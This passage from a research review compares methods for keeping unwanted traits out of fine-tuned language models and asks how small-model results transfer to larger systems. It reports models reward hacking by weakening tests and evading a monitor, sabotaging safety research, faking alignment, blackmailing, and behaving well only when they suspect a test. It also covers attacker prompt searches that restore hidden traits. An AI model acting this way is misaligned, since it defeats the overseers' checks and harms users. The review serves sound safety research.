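where a is the correct reply to question q and m is the median length of the vocabulary's rows. The second term discourages the new rows from growing longer than that.

Fine-tuning then follows the stratified method, with ⟨z⟩ as the whole inoculation prompt and 500 clean examples repeated to fill half of the run. Before deployment, the developer deletes the token's rows. If a user types "⟨z⟩", the model receives a few ordinary characters instead of the deleted token.

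Africa and Holmes compared several methods on dangerous extreme-sports advice, with historical background as the wanted trait. Each table cell gives results for Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-4-31B and OLMo-3.1-32B, in that order. The first column of results shows the share of misaligned answers to general questions when a user types the English inoculation prompt or a close variant. The second shows the sports advice's danger score out of 100 when the prompt did not ask for danger.

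| Method | Misaligned under the typed prompt (%) | Danger under other prompts | Answers with historical background (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inoculation | 54.2 / 38.7 / 1.7 | 88.7 / 76.9 / 42.5 | 89.7 / 94.5 / 49.5 |
| Plain inoculation | 43.9 / 28.7 / 13.9 | 28.5 / 19.4 / 42.4 | 19.3 / 14.3 / 25.8 |
| Stratified | 32.1 / 19.5 / 12.2 | 13.7 / 12.4 / 24.4 | 96.2 / 77.0 / 48.5 |
| Stratified, more clean data | 27.9 / 14.6 / 7.2 | 12.8 / 10.6 / 21.0 | 96.7 / 85.8 / 58.7 |
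| Stratified with password | 4.0 / 4.6 / 2.8 | 12.9 / 11.9 / 23.9 | 97.0 / 65.5 / 44.0 |
| Neologism | 0.1 / 5.6 / 1.0 | 11.9 / 12.0 / 21.6 | 98.5 / 89.2 / 48.8 |
| Inoculation adapter | 8.4 / 44.3 / 1.0 | 32.1 / 22.0 / 32.0 | 2.5 / 6.0 / 1.3 |
| Gradient routing | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 8.4 / 7.9 / 11.2 | 89.2 / 12.7 / 75.7 |

The results in the table independently confirm that stratified inoculation keeps much more of the wanted trait than plain inoculation does. The new token's advantage is almost entirely in the first column. When Qwen was given the English prompt, 32.1% of its answers were misaligned after stratified inoculation, compared with 0.1% after neologism inoculation.

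An attacker with access to a model's weights can still find a more effective prompt than that one. Africa and Holmes used the weights to search automatically for system prompts that would bring back dangerous advice. On sports questions, the neologism models given these prompts produced believable dangerous advice in 71% of answers on Gemma, 42% on OLMo and 4% on Qwen. The prompts were mostly gibberish, with some fragmentary requests for wrong advice.

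### Where the new token fails

Neologism inoculation did little to reduce sycophancy. On Wichers and colleagues' maths problems, Qwen agreed with wrong answers 27.4% of the time after neologism inoculation, compared with 17.7% after stratified inoculation and 29.8% with no inoculation. The trait still appeared without the new token, even though no typed prompt came close to matching the token's effect on the model's activations.

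Inoculation failed differently on the harassment data. When a user typed the English prompt, which asks for a mean and disrespectful reply, Qwen scored 50.0 for harassment after neologism inoculation and 25.4 after stratified inoculation. The original Qwen scored 59, which means much of this harassment is ordinary obedience to an instruction to be rude. Obedience doesn't explain Gemma's result, because its score rose from 13 originally to 54.2 after neologism inoculation.

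The method also reduced some wanted behaviour in OLMo. After training on medical advice, the model gave historical background in 14.8% of its answers, compared with 54.7% after stratified inoculation.

Africa and Holmes conclude that their method hides the trait behind the token rather than deleting it. When they put the token's row back into a deployed model, the trait returned. Giving the token a meaning helps prevent users from bringing the trait back. In a control that skipped this step and left the token as a copy of "thing", typing "thing" brought the trait back in Qwen. When the token had a random row instead, typing the letter "z" worked. Hiding a trait may be useful to a developer who wants to give only trusted users access to, say, knowledge of cyberattacks. It is less suitable for a model with public weights, because anyone can search for prompts that bring the trait back.

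### Adapters that carry the trait

An inoculation adapter supplies the trait through weights instead of a prompt. Riché and colleagues first train a LoRA on the unwanted trait alone, using ordinary chats that another model has rewritten to show it. They freeze this adapter and attach it while a second LoRA learns from the flawed data, so that the model computes with

W = W₀ + BᵤAᵤ + BA

where BᵤAᵤ is the frozen adapter. Training changes only BA, and the developer discards BᵤAᵤ afterwards. A frozen adapter with random weights of the same overall size gave almost no protection, so the adapter has to contain the trait.

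The method works even when no prompt can bring out the trait. In one experiment, the training answers were in French, encoded with a cipher that shifted each letter according to its position in the word. The researchers wanted the model to learn French but not the cipher. An inoculation prompt failed because the model couldn't yet write the cipher on request. With an adapter, the model learned to answer in plain French without reliably learning the cipher, although it never saw an unencoded French word in training.

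Adapters also left fewer triggers. In three experiments where plain inoculation created triggers, Riché and colleagues tried negations of the inoculation prompt, prompts with the same structure, and prompts that shared its keywords. None of these brought out more of the unwanted trait in the adapter-trained models than in the original models. A version that learned when to apply the adapter retained more of the wanted trait, but a few weak triggers returned.

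Africa and Holmes got much worse results. Hardly any wanted behaviour survived, and on Gemma the typed prompt caused more misalignment in the defended model than in the undefended one. Their learning rate was a tenth of the one Riché and colleagues used on similar data, but undefended models learned the wanted trait well at that rate, so the lower rate can't fully explain the results. Riché and colleagues also found that the basic adapter retains less wanted behaviour than plain inoculation. An adapter therefore makes most sense for a trait that no prompt can elicit.

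### Routing a trait into weights that can be deleted

Gradient routing is meant to remove the trait itself by controlling which weights learn from which examples. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the method and tested it in settings including a game where an agent should collect diamonds and avoid ghosts. An agent trained with gradient routing and 5% oversight did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much oversight.

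Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, adapted it to language models. They add two small sets of weights to every layer, one to keep and one to delete. A monitor flags answers that show the unwanted behaviour, and the two sets learn from different gradients:

g_keep = ∇L(unflagged) + ∇L(anchor)

g_delete = ∇L(unflagged) + 2∇L(flagged)

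The anchor examples come from similar tasks that offer no way to cheat, and the model answers them with the deletable weights switched off. This trains the model in the form the developer will deploy.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B learned arithmetic puzzles by reinforcement learning. It had to return a solution and the code that tested it, so it could cheat by weakening the test. The monitor flagged only tests that always passed. When Ward and colleagues penalized flagged answers, the model stopped using such tests, but on about 26% of puzzles it removed a rule from the test, and the monitor didn't detect this. Routing leaves the reward unchanged, so the model earns no extra reward by evading the monitor. Before deletion, the routed model cheated with always-passing tests on up to 38% of puzzles. After deletion, it almost never cheated in any way, and its solve rate was about 16 percentage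 points higher than before training.

With plain inoculation or preventative steering, the model still cheated sometimes and learned the task less well than with routing. But inoculation did as well as routing in a variant where only half of the puzzles allowed cheating. Routing can also work in supervised training. Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on coding sessions that contained cheating, and the routed model never cheated, even when prompts encouraged it. It solved as many problems as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

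Africa and Holmes found that routing's main weakness is that it can remove wanted traits. Even though they flagged every harmful example and tuned the learning rate for each model, only 12.7% of Gemma's sports answers still included historical background. The harmful examples had also contained this background, so deleting the weights probably removed some of the habit. Routing also failed completely in 3 of 23 model-task combinations. When it worked, it usually leaked less than neologism inoculation, and it succeeded on harassment, where neologism inoculation had failed.

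### Training after or before inoculation

A developer who has already inoculated a model can try to disarm the prompt. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, the inoculated model answers questions without the prompt, and further training teaches it to give the same answers when the prompt is present. For each question x and earlier answer y, training lowers

−log P(y | inoculation prompt, x)

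Across three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, misalignment under the restored prompt fell almost to zero and stayed there without the prompt. Paraphrases and indirect cues also lost most of their effect. The test used only 40 answers for each combination of model, dataset and prompt, so even if none is misaligned, the 95% Wilson interval extends to about 9%. The experiment also included no wanted trait, so it did not test how much of one would survive.

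Inoculation midtraining starts much earlier, between pretraining and instruction tuning. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* trained a base model with 120 billion weights on 600 million tokens, half of them from documents about AI systems that misbehave only in a "quarantine" context marked by a new token. The researchers later fine-tuned the model on risky advice under that token, then tested it without the token. It gave risky advice 21% of the time and averaged 17% on broader tests of misalignment. A control model that had the same prompts but not the quarantine documents reached 49% and 41%.

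Plain inoculation still prevented risky advice better and kept more of the wanted styles, such as German. Broad misalignment was similar with both methods. Prompts like those used in fine-tuning brought some misalignment back even without the token, and the benefit did not carry over reliably to models with 30 and 550 billion parameters. There is currently little reason to choose this method over a prompt, which takes almost no effort to add.

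### Requirements, costs and remaining risks

All of these methods except gradient routing need a description or examples of the unwanted trait before the main fine-tuning run. Gradient routing needs a monitor that detects at least some cases of the trait.

| Method | What the developer needs in advance | Added cost | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratified inoculation | A few examples that are almost certainly clean | Sorting the data | The inoculation prompt still triggers the trait |
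| Neologism inoculation | About 1,000 matched pairs of answers, plus clean examples | A short run that trains two rows | The trait, behind a token that users cannot type |
| Inoculation adapter | Separate data that shows only the unwanted trait | Training a second LoRA | Often less of the wanted trait |
| Gradient routing | A partly reliable monitor and tasks that rule out cheating | Extra weights and careful tuning | Some wanted behaviour may disappear with the deleted weights |
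| Consistency training | The prompt that triggers the trait | Another round of fine-tuning | Possible triggers unlike the known one |
| Inoculation midtraining | The general kind of misbehaviour, before instruction tuning | Hundreds of millions of training tokens | Substantial misalignment, and more under similar prompts |

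## What small-model studies show about larger systems

Most experiments on traits use LoRA, a few thousand training examples and models with 7 to 32 billion weights. Companies deploy much larger models and train them in several stages that outside researchers can't repeat. How well results from the small experiments apply to deployed models depends on what someone wants to conclude from them.

Grant and colleagues found that preventative steering cut a seven-billion-parameter model's malice score from 91.7 to 33.3. This result might support the claim that an effect exists (steering during training can keep a trait out of a model), that a mechanism operates (steering works by reversing training's push towards malice), or that the effect has a certain size (steering prevents about two-thirds of the trait). People also use such results to argue that one defence works better than another or,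 when a score is close to zero, that a danger is absent. One clear case can establish that an effect exists, but a large model may be unsafe even if every small model tested is harmless.

### Size and emergent misalignment

Schreiber and Goldstein tested the widest range of model sizes, fine-tuning 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion weights on 5,400 code samples in a single pass of 43 steps. The table covers the five models whose alignment differed significantly between copies trained on secure and insecure code in at least one of two runs. It gives the size of that gap on a ten-point scale.

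| Model | Weights (billions) | Gap, first run | Gap, second run | Significant in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06 | 4.42 | Both runs |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02 | 1.21 | Both runs |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 | 2.29 | Second run |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 | 2.06 | Second run |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 | 1.00 | Second run |

The correlation between model size and the average gap was 0.67 when GPT-4o was included at an estimated 200 billion weights. For 13 models, the usual formula gives a 95% interval from about 0.19 to 0.89, so the true relationship could be weak or very strong. Most of the correlation comes from the few models above 200 billion weights, and two of those are versions of DeepSeek-V3.1. The pattern may not hold among smaller models. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study by Dickson and colleagues of models with 1 to 32 billion weights, in which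 the larger models were less misaligned, though the trend was not statistically significant.

Differences in training data explain most of the apparent conflict between these results and Turner and colleagues' discovery of emergent misalignment in a model with only 0.5 billion weights. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 models they trained became significantly misaligned. They also cite Chua and colleagues' results on one model, Qwen3-32B, which gave about 42% misaligned answers after training on bad medical data and none after training on insecure code. Kaczér and colleagues' seven-billion-weight model showed the same contrast between bad legal advice and insecure code. The apparent threshold of 200 billion weights therefore applies to insecure code, not to emergent misalignment in general.

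Part of the contrast comes from the test. Questions about harm and safety overlap in subject with dangerous medical advice, so a model trained on that advice can score badly on them without having changed broadly. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, only 7 of the 12 medical models got worse, about the same share as after training on code. Small models may also be less able to recognise a security hole, and training on code that a model doesn't recognise as harmful is less likely to make it adopt a malicious character.

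Model size still mattered with medical data, where its correlation with misalignment was 0.90. So tests on a small model can show that a type of data is dangerous, but a larger model trained on it may give misaligned answers far more often. Finding no effect in small models is much weaker evidence that larger ones are safe. Someone who had tested insecure code only on models below 30 billion weights would have found no consistent effect and might have wrongly concluded that it was safe to use on larger models.

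The timing of misalignment also depends on the training data. When models were fine-tuned on insecure code, misalignment appeared so late that Schreiber and Goldstein could often prevent it by stopping early. On medical data, it appeared after models had learned 38.6% of the task, and stopping early enough to prevent it never preserved 90% of what the model was supposed to learn.

Early stopping can also leave a hidden trait. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well as a copy trained on secure code, but the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved like the fully trained, misaligned version. OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't give customers the intermediate copies that early stopping requires, so Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o at 3% of the default learning rate instead. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the coding skill. They tried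 only one reduced rate, so a better setting may exist.

### Cheating learned through reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model has to find bad answers itself. Many coding tasks reward a model for passing tests, and tampering with the tests is one form of reward hacking.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied how models come to cheat in this way. In its task, the model gets a few numbers and must write an expression that equals a target. One file holds the puzzle and another holds the test, and the model can edit both. An answer counts as cheating if it passes the test without solving the original puzzle.

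Khalifa and colleagues put eight models straight into reinforcement learning, and only two learned to cheat. They then gave the other six supervised training on 15,599 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which happened to cheat. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96% of puzzles at temperature 0 and 85% at temperature 1. Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, still almost never cheated.

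Llama-3.2-3B also seemed fairly resistant at first, with a rate below 20%. But when Khalifa and colleagues trained it on 2,000 solutions, 5% of which cheated, its rate eventually rose to about 80%. This smaller dataset contained only 100 cheating examples, compared with about 187 in the larger one, so their share seems to have mattered more than their number. The model's earlier resistance was partly a result of the data mix, which a study using only the first mix would have missed.

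The tendency to cheat also spread to other coding problems. On HumanEval, a standard programming benchmark, the share of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's apparently successful solutions that relied on cheating rose from 3% to 38%. The model had learned to override tests in the puzzles, but on HumanEval it copied expected answers into its code, so it had learned something more general than one trick.

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether learning to cheat leads to broader misalignment. They told Claude models about possible hacks, through prompts or synthetic documents, and then trained them in some of the company's production coding environments. Models that learned to cheat also cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share their developer's aims. This is the best evidence that emergent misalignment can arise in a company's real training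 environments, although the researchers had made the hacks easier to find.

Attempts to reproduce the result on open models have had mixed success. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK government's AI Security Institute trained four models ranging from 7 to 120 billion weights. When the prompt included hints about the hacks, all four models learned to cheat in most settings, but the broader misalignment was inconsistent.

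When the models learned about the hacks from documents, Olmo 3 7B showed more misaligned behaviour than the 32B version, contrary to what Schreiber and Goldstein's results might suggest. Two runs of the 7B model averaged 12.8% and 10.0% across six tests, compared with 6.3% and 5.7% for the 32B model. Much of the 7B model's score came from one test, in which it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. In one run it did so 65% of the time, while its rates on the other tests were 5.5% or lower. With hints in the prompt, gpt-oss-120B showed almost no increase in misalignment.

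Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a more consistent effect in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained the model on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests and repeated the training five times. They measured misalignment with an automated auditor and two workplace scenarios, one where the model could blackmail someone and one where it could frame a colleague. The model was clearly more misaligned after runs in which it learned to cheat than after runs in which it did not.

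A dose of reinforcement learning is hard to compare with a dose of supervised training. Jose and Stastny used a method called GRPO, in which the model writes a group of answers to each problem and training favours those with above-average rewards. The weight on answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

where rᵢ is the answer's reward, and r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one answer out of four passes by cheating and the others earn nothing, its weight is about 1.7 and each of the others gets −0.6. Once all four cheat successfully, every reward equals the mean and all the weights are zero. Training then has almost no further effect, whereas supervised training on cheating answers keeps pushing the model to copy them. Longer reinforcement learning on the same problems therefore doesn't necessarily mean more training in cheating.

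### What inoculation prevents in reinforcement learning

MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried inoculation, in which they trained models with a system prompt that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The models still cheated but did not become broadly misaligned. Later tests have produced conflicting results on how well inoculation works, partly because they measure different outcomes.

| Study | Models | Outcome measured | Result with inoculation |
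|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Claude | Broad misalignment | Prevented |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama-3.3-70B | Broad misalignment | Close to models that never cheated |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3 and gpt-oss | Broad misalignment | No measurable benefit |
| Khalifa and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Cheating and correct solutions | Little cheating, but fewer correct solutions |
| Wong and colleagues | Not compared here | Cheating | Partial protection, according to Africa and Holmes |

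Both clean results are about broad misalignment. Preventing the cheating itself is harder, and Ward and colleagues' inoculated model also still cheated on some arithmetic puzzles. The negative result on broad misalignment is weak evidence because the models had little misalignment to prevent. A prompt that encouraged hacking even led to the highest average misalignment rate, but Golechha and colleagues agreed with a reader that the low rates and wide error bars make this hard to interpret.

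Khalifa and colleagues found that an inoculation prompt can hinder a model from learning its task during reinforcement learning, a harm that supervised experiments can't reveal. In supervised training, the prompt leaves the training answers unchanged, but in reinforcement learning, a prompt that asks for cheating changes the answers the model writes and so changes what gets rewarded. If cheating earns rewards from the start, training puts less pressure on the model to learn the task. In their experiment, the rate of correct solutions dropped early in training and only partly recovered. Inoculation did no such harm in Kaczér and colleagues' maths experiment, where the tasks offered no way to cheat, although steering stopped the model from learning.

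Two other defences preserved the skill better. Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples before supervised training. Cheating stayed near zero, and the model correctly solved about 78% of puzzles, the best result of any method. Reducing the reward for cheating also let the model keep improving. Filtering probably worked here because the bad examples were easy to identify and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct didn't learn to cheat without them. The ranking of defences may therefore depend on the training method and the source of the trait as well as the model's size.

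Jose and Stastny also tested whether a developer could inoculate a model before reinforcement learning begins. They trained Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find faults in training environments. The model's answers to direct questions, its arguments in debates and its judgements of its own cheating then reflected this view. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had not been trained on the documents.

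A second set of documents linked reward hacking to consequentialism, the view that the results of an act determine whether it is right. The original model had no strong link between the two. After learning to cheat, the model trained on these documents gave consequentialist reasons much more often. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one. They used only one model and far less text than a developer could, so a larger effort might override an old association. Their result shows that a model's stated views are poor evidence of how later training will change it.

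Anthropic already uses inoculation in production. According to Africa and Holmes, the company applied it in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model released to a limited group in April 2026. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that the company also checked Mythos Preview's training environments for possible hacks and monitored the model's behaviour during training. The checks missed some faulty environments. Using inoculation in these models is good evidence that it is practical at the largest scale, but measuring how much it adds would require a comparison with a model trained without it.

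Anthropic is also cautious about applying results from one Claude model to another. In its experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 models, small changes to production training did not readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment. In the update, Anthropic notes that Mythos Preview is much more capable, and that this significantly limits its confidence that the finding still applies. If results may not transfer between two Claude models, researchers should be even more cautious about applying results from a model with seven billion weights to larger systems.

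### Habits and traits in production models

Developers seldom train two copies of a production model that differ in only one respect, but they can observe traits that nobody deliberately trained into it. The best-documented example is ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins, which OpenAI traced mainly to a reward for its optional "Nerdy" personality. This reward tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked.

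ChatGPT's Nerdy answers mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as its other answers, although training had raised the rate by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. These findings are compatible. If the rate rises from 1% to 3% with the prompt and from 0.01% to 0.03% without it, both rates have tripled, but the rate with the prompt is still 100 times as high.

Small studies had already shown that training can tie a behaviour to a prompt and that the behaviour can then appear without that prompt. The goblin case shows that the same can happen in a large production model. It also suggests that a habit can pass from one model to the next through training data. The evidence that the reward caused the habit is strong but indirect. A direct test would be to train the same model again without the reward.

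The habit was hard to notice at first. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, but OpenAI did not consider the level alarming. It found the connection with the Nerdy personality only after GPT-5.4, when the increase was larger. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, so OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning goblins to the prompt for its coding tool, Codex.

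A typical trait test would probably have missed such a rare habit. If a behaviour appears in one answer in a thousand, a test with 200 independent answers has an 82% chance of containing no examples of it. Even with 800 answers, the chance is 45%. In a service with millions of users, the same behaviour would appear many times a day.

Traits in other production models seem to come from different stages of training. Google DeepMind compared the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The two kinds behaved very similarly on ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, a coding task that allowed cheating and 50,000 user prompts. For Gemini, experiments on supervised fine-tuning therefore study the stage that matters most for safety. Google DeepMind warns against assuming the same of other model families, and the goblin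 case supports that caution. Anthropic believes that blackmail by Claude models in tests comes from pretraining, and that later training did not suppress it enough.

Developers can also use supervised training to add traits they want. Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents describing certain values and then on synthetic chats that demonstrated those values. The chats instilled the traits robustly, and the model showed them even in situations unlike the training data.

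OpenAI obtained a similar result with reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) added to an ordinary training mix a small amount of data for rewarding traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare in realistic conversations. On 44 of 53 benchmarks, including tests of deception and reward hacking, the resulting model did better than one trained with the same computing power but without this data.

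The researchers then restricted the beneficial data to health conversations, and behaviour still improved on tests unrelated to health. When they instead removed all health and science examples, the model still improved on health tests. This is the beneficial counterpart of emergent misalignment. The results are good evidence that the spread of traits between subjects isn't limited to small models or harmful data. Many of the benchmarks measure related behaviour, though, so the 44 improvements are not independent confirmations.

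The new model also resisted prompts that asked it to behave badly, while still following helpful ones. After fine-tuning on inaccurate medical advice, it kept much more of its alignment on other subjects than a comparison model did. But the comparison model had not been trained with reinforcement learning, so Jagadeesh and colleagues can't yet tell whether the beneficial data protected the new model or whether ordinary reinforcement learning would have done the same.

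### Models that suspect a test

Large models may recognise that they are being tested, which makes their scores less reliable. This problem rarely affects small models. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that a model suspects a test in a share w of cases. If it misbehaves at a rate t when it suspects a test and at a rate d when it does not, the measured rate is

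wt + (1 − w)d

Suppose the model suspects a test in 96% of its test answers (w = 0.96), never misbehaves when it does, and misbehaves 10% of the time otherwise. The measured rate of misbehavior would then be 0.4%, but the rate in real use would be 10% if the model never suspected a test there. Collecting more answers helps only slowly, because the model would be unsuspecting in just 32 out of 800.

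The 96% figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2's scores are off by that much. A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing so, and it may believe so without changing its behaviour. Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people outside the test by tampering with software they relied on. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

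Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model suspects it is in a simulation. Good behaviour in that situation deserves less weight, because the model may behave well only when it expects someone to be watching.

Evaluators can't always tell from a model's writing whether it suspects a test. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* (2026), Anthropic's interpretability tools indicated that Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts without mentioning it in writing. This figure can't be compared with the 96% because it comes from a different model and measure. The finding suggests that evaluators should examine activations as well as written reasoning. Methods developed on small models may help them do so, even when the small models' scores don't apply to larger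 models.

### How well each claim carries over

The table sets out the evidence from larger systems for each kind of claim, along with a test that would strengthen or refute it.

| Claim | Support from larger systems | Missing test |
|---|---|---|
| An effect exists: narrow training can change behaviour broadly | Strong. It occurs in GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude, and beneficial training spreads too | A full production run with a small, realistic share of bad data |
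| A mechanism operates: training shifts a general character | Moderate. Features linked to characters control misalignment in GPT-4o | Changing such features during the reinforcement learning of a larger model |
| A mechanism operates: steering reverses the push towards a trait | Weak. The direct measurements come from models with 4 to 14 billion weights | The same gradient measurements in a model above 200 billion weights |
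| An effect has a certain rate | Weak. Rates change with the data, model family, size and test | Several sizes of one model family, with the same data and judge and many seeds |
| One defence beats another | Weak. Rankings and best settings change with the model and training method | A comparison that tunes each defence separately for each size, in both supervised and reinforcement learning |
| Inoculation limits broad misalignment from reward hacking | Moderate. It worked in Claude and Llama-3.3-70B, but one test on other models found no benefit | Two otherwise identical production runs, one without inoculation |
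| A danger is absent | Very weak. Small models can miss effects that appear with more weights or different data | Large samples from realistic tasks, with cues from training and a check for suspicion of a test |
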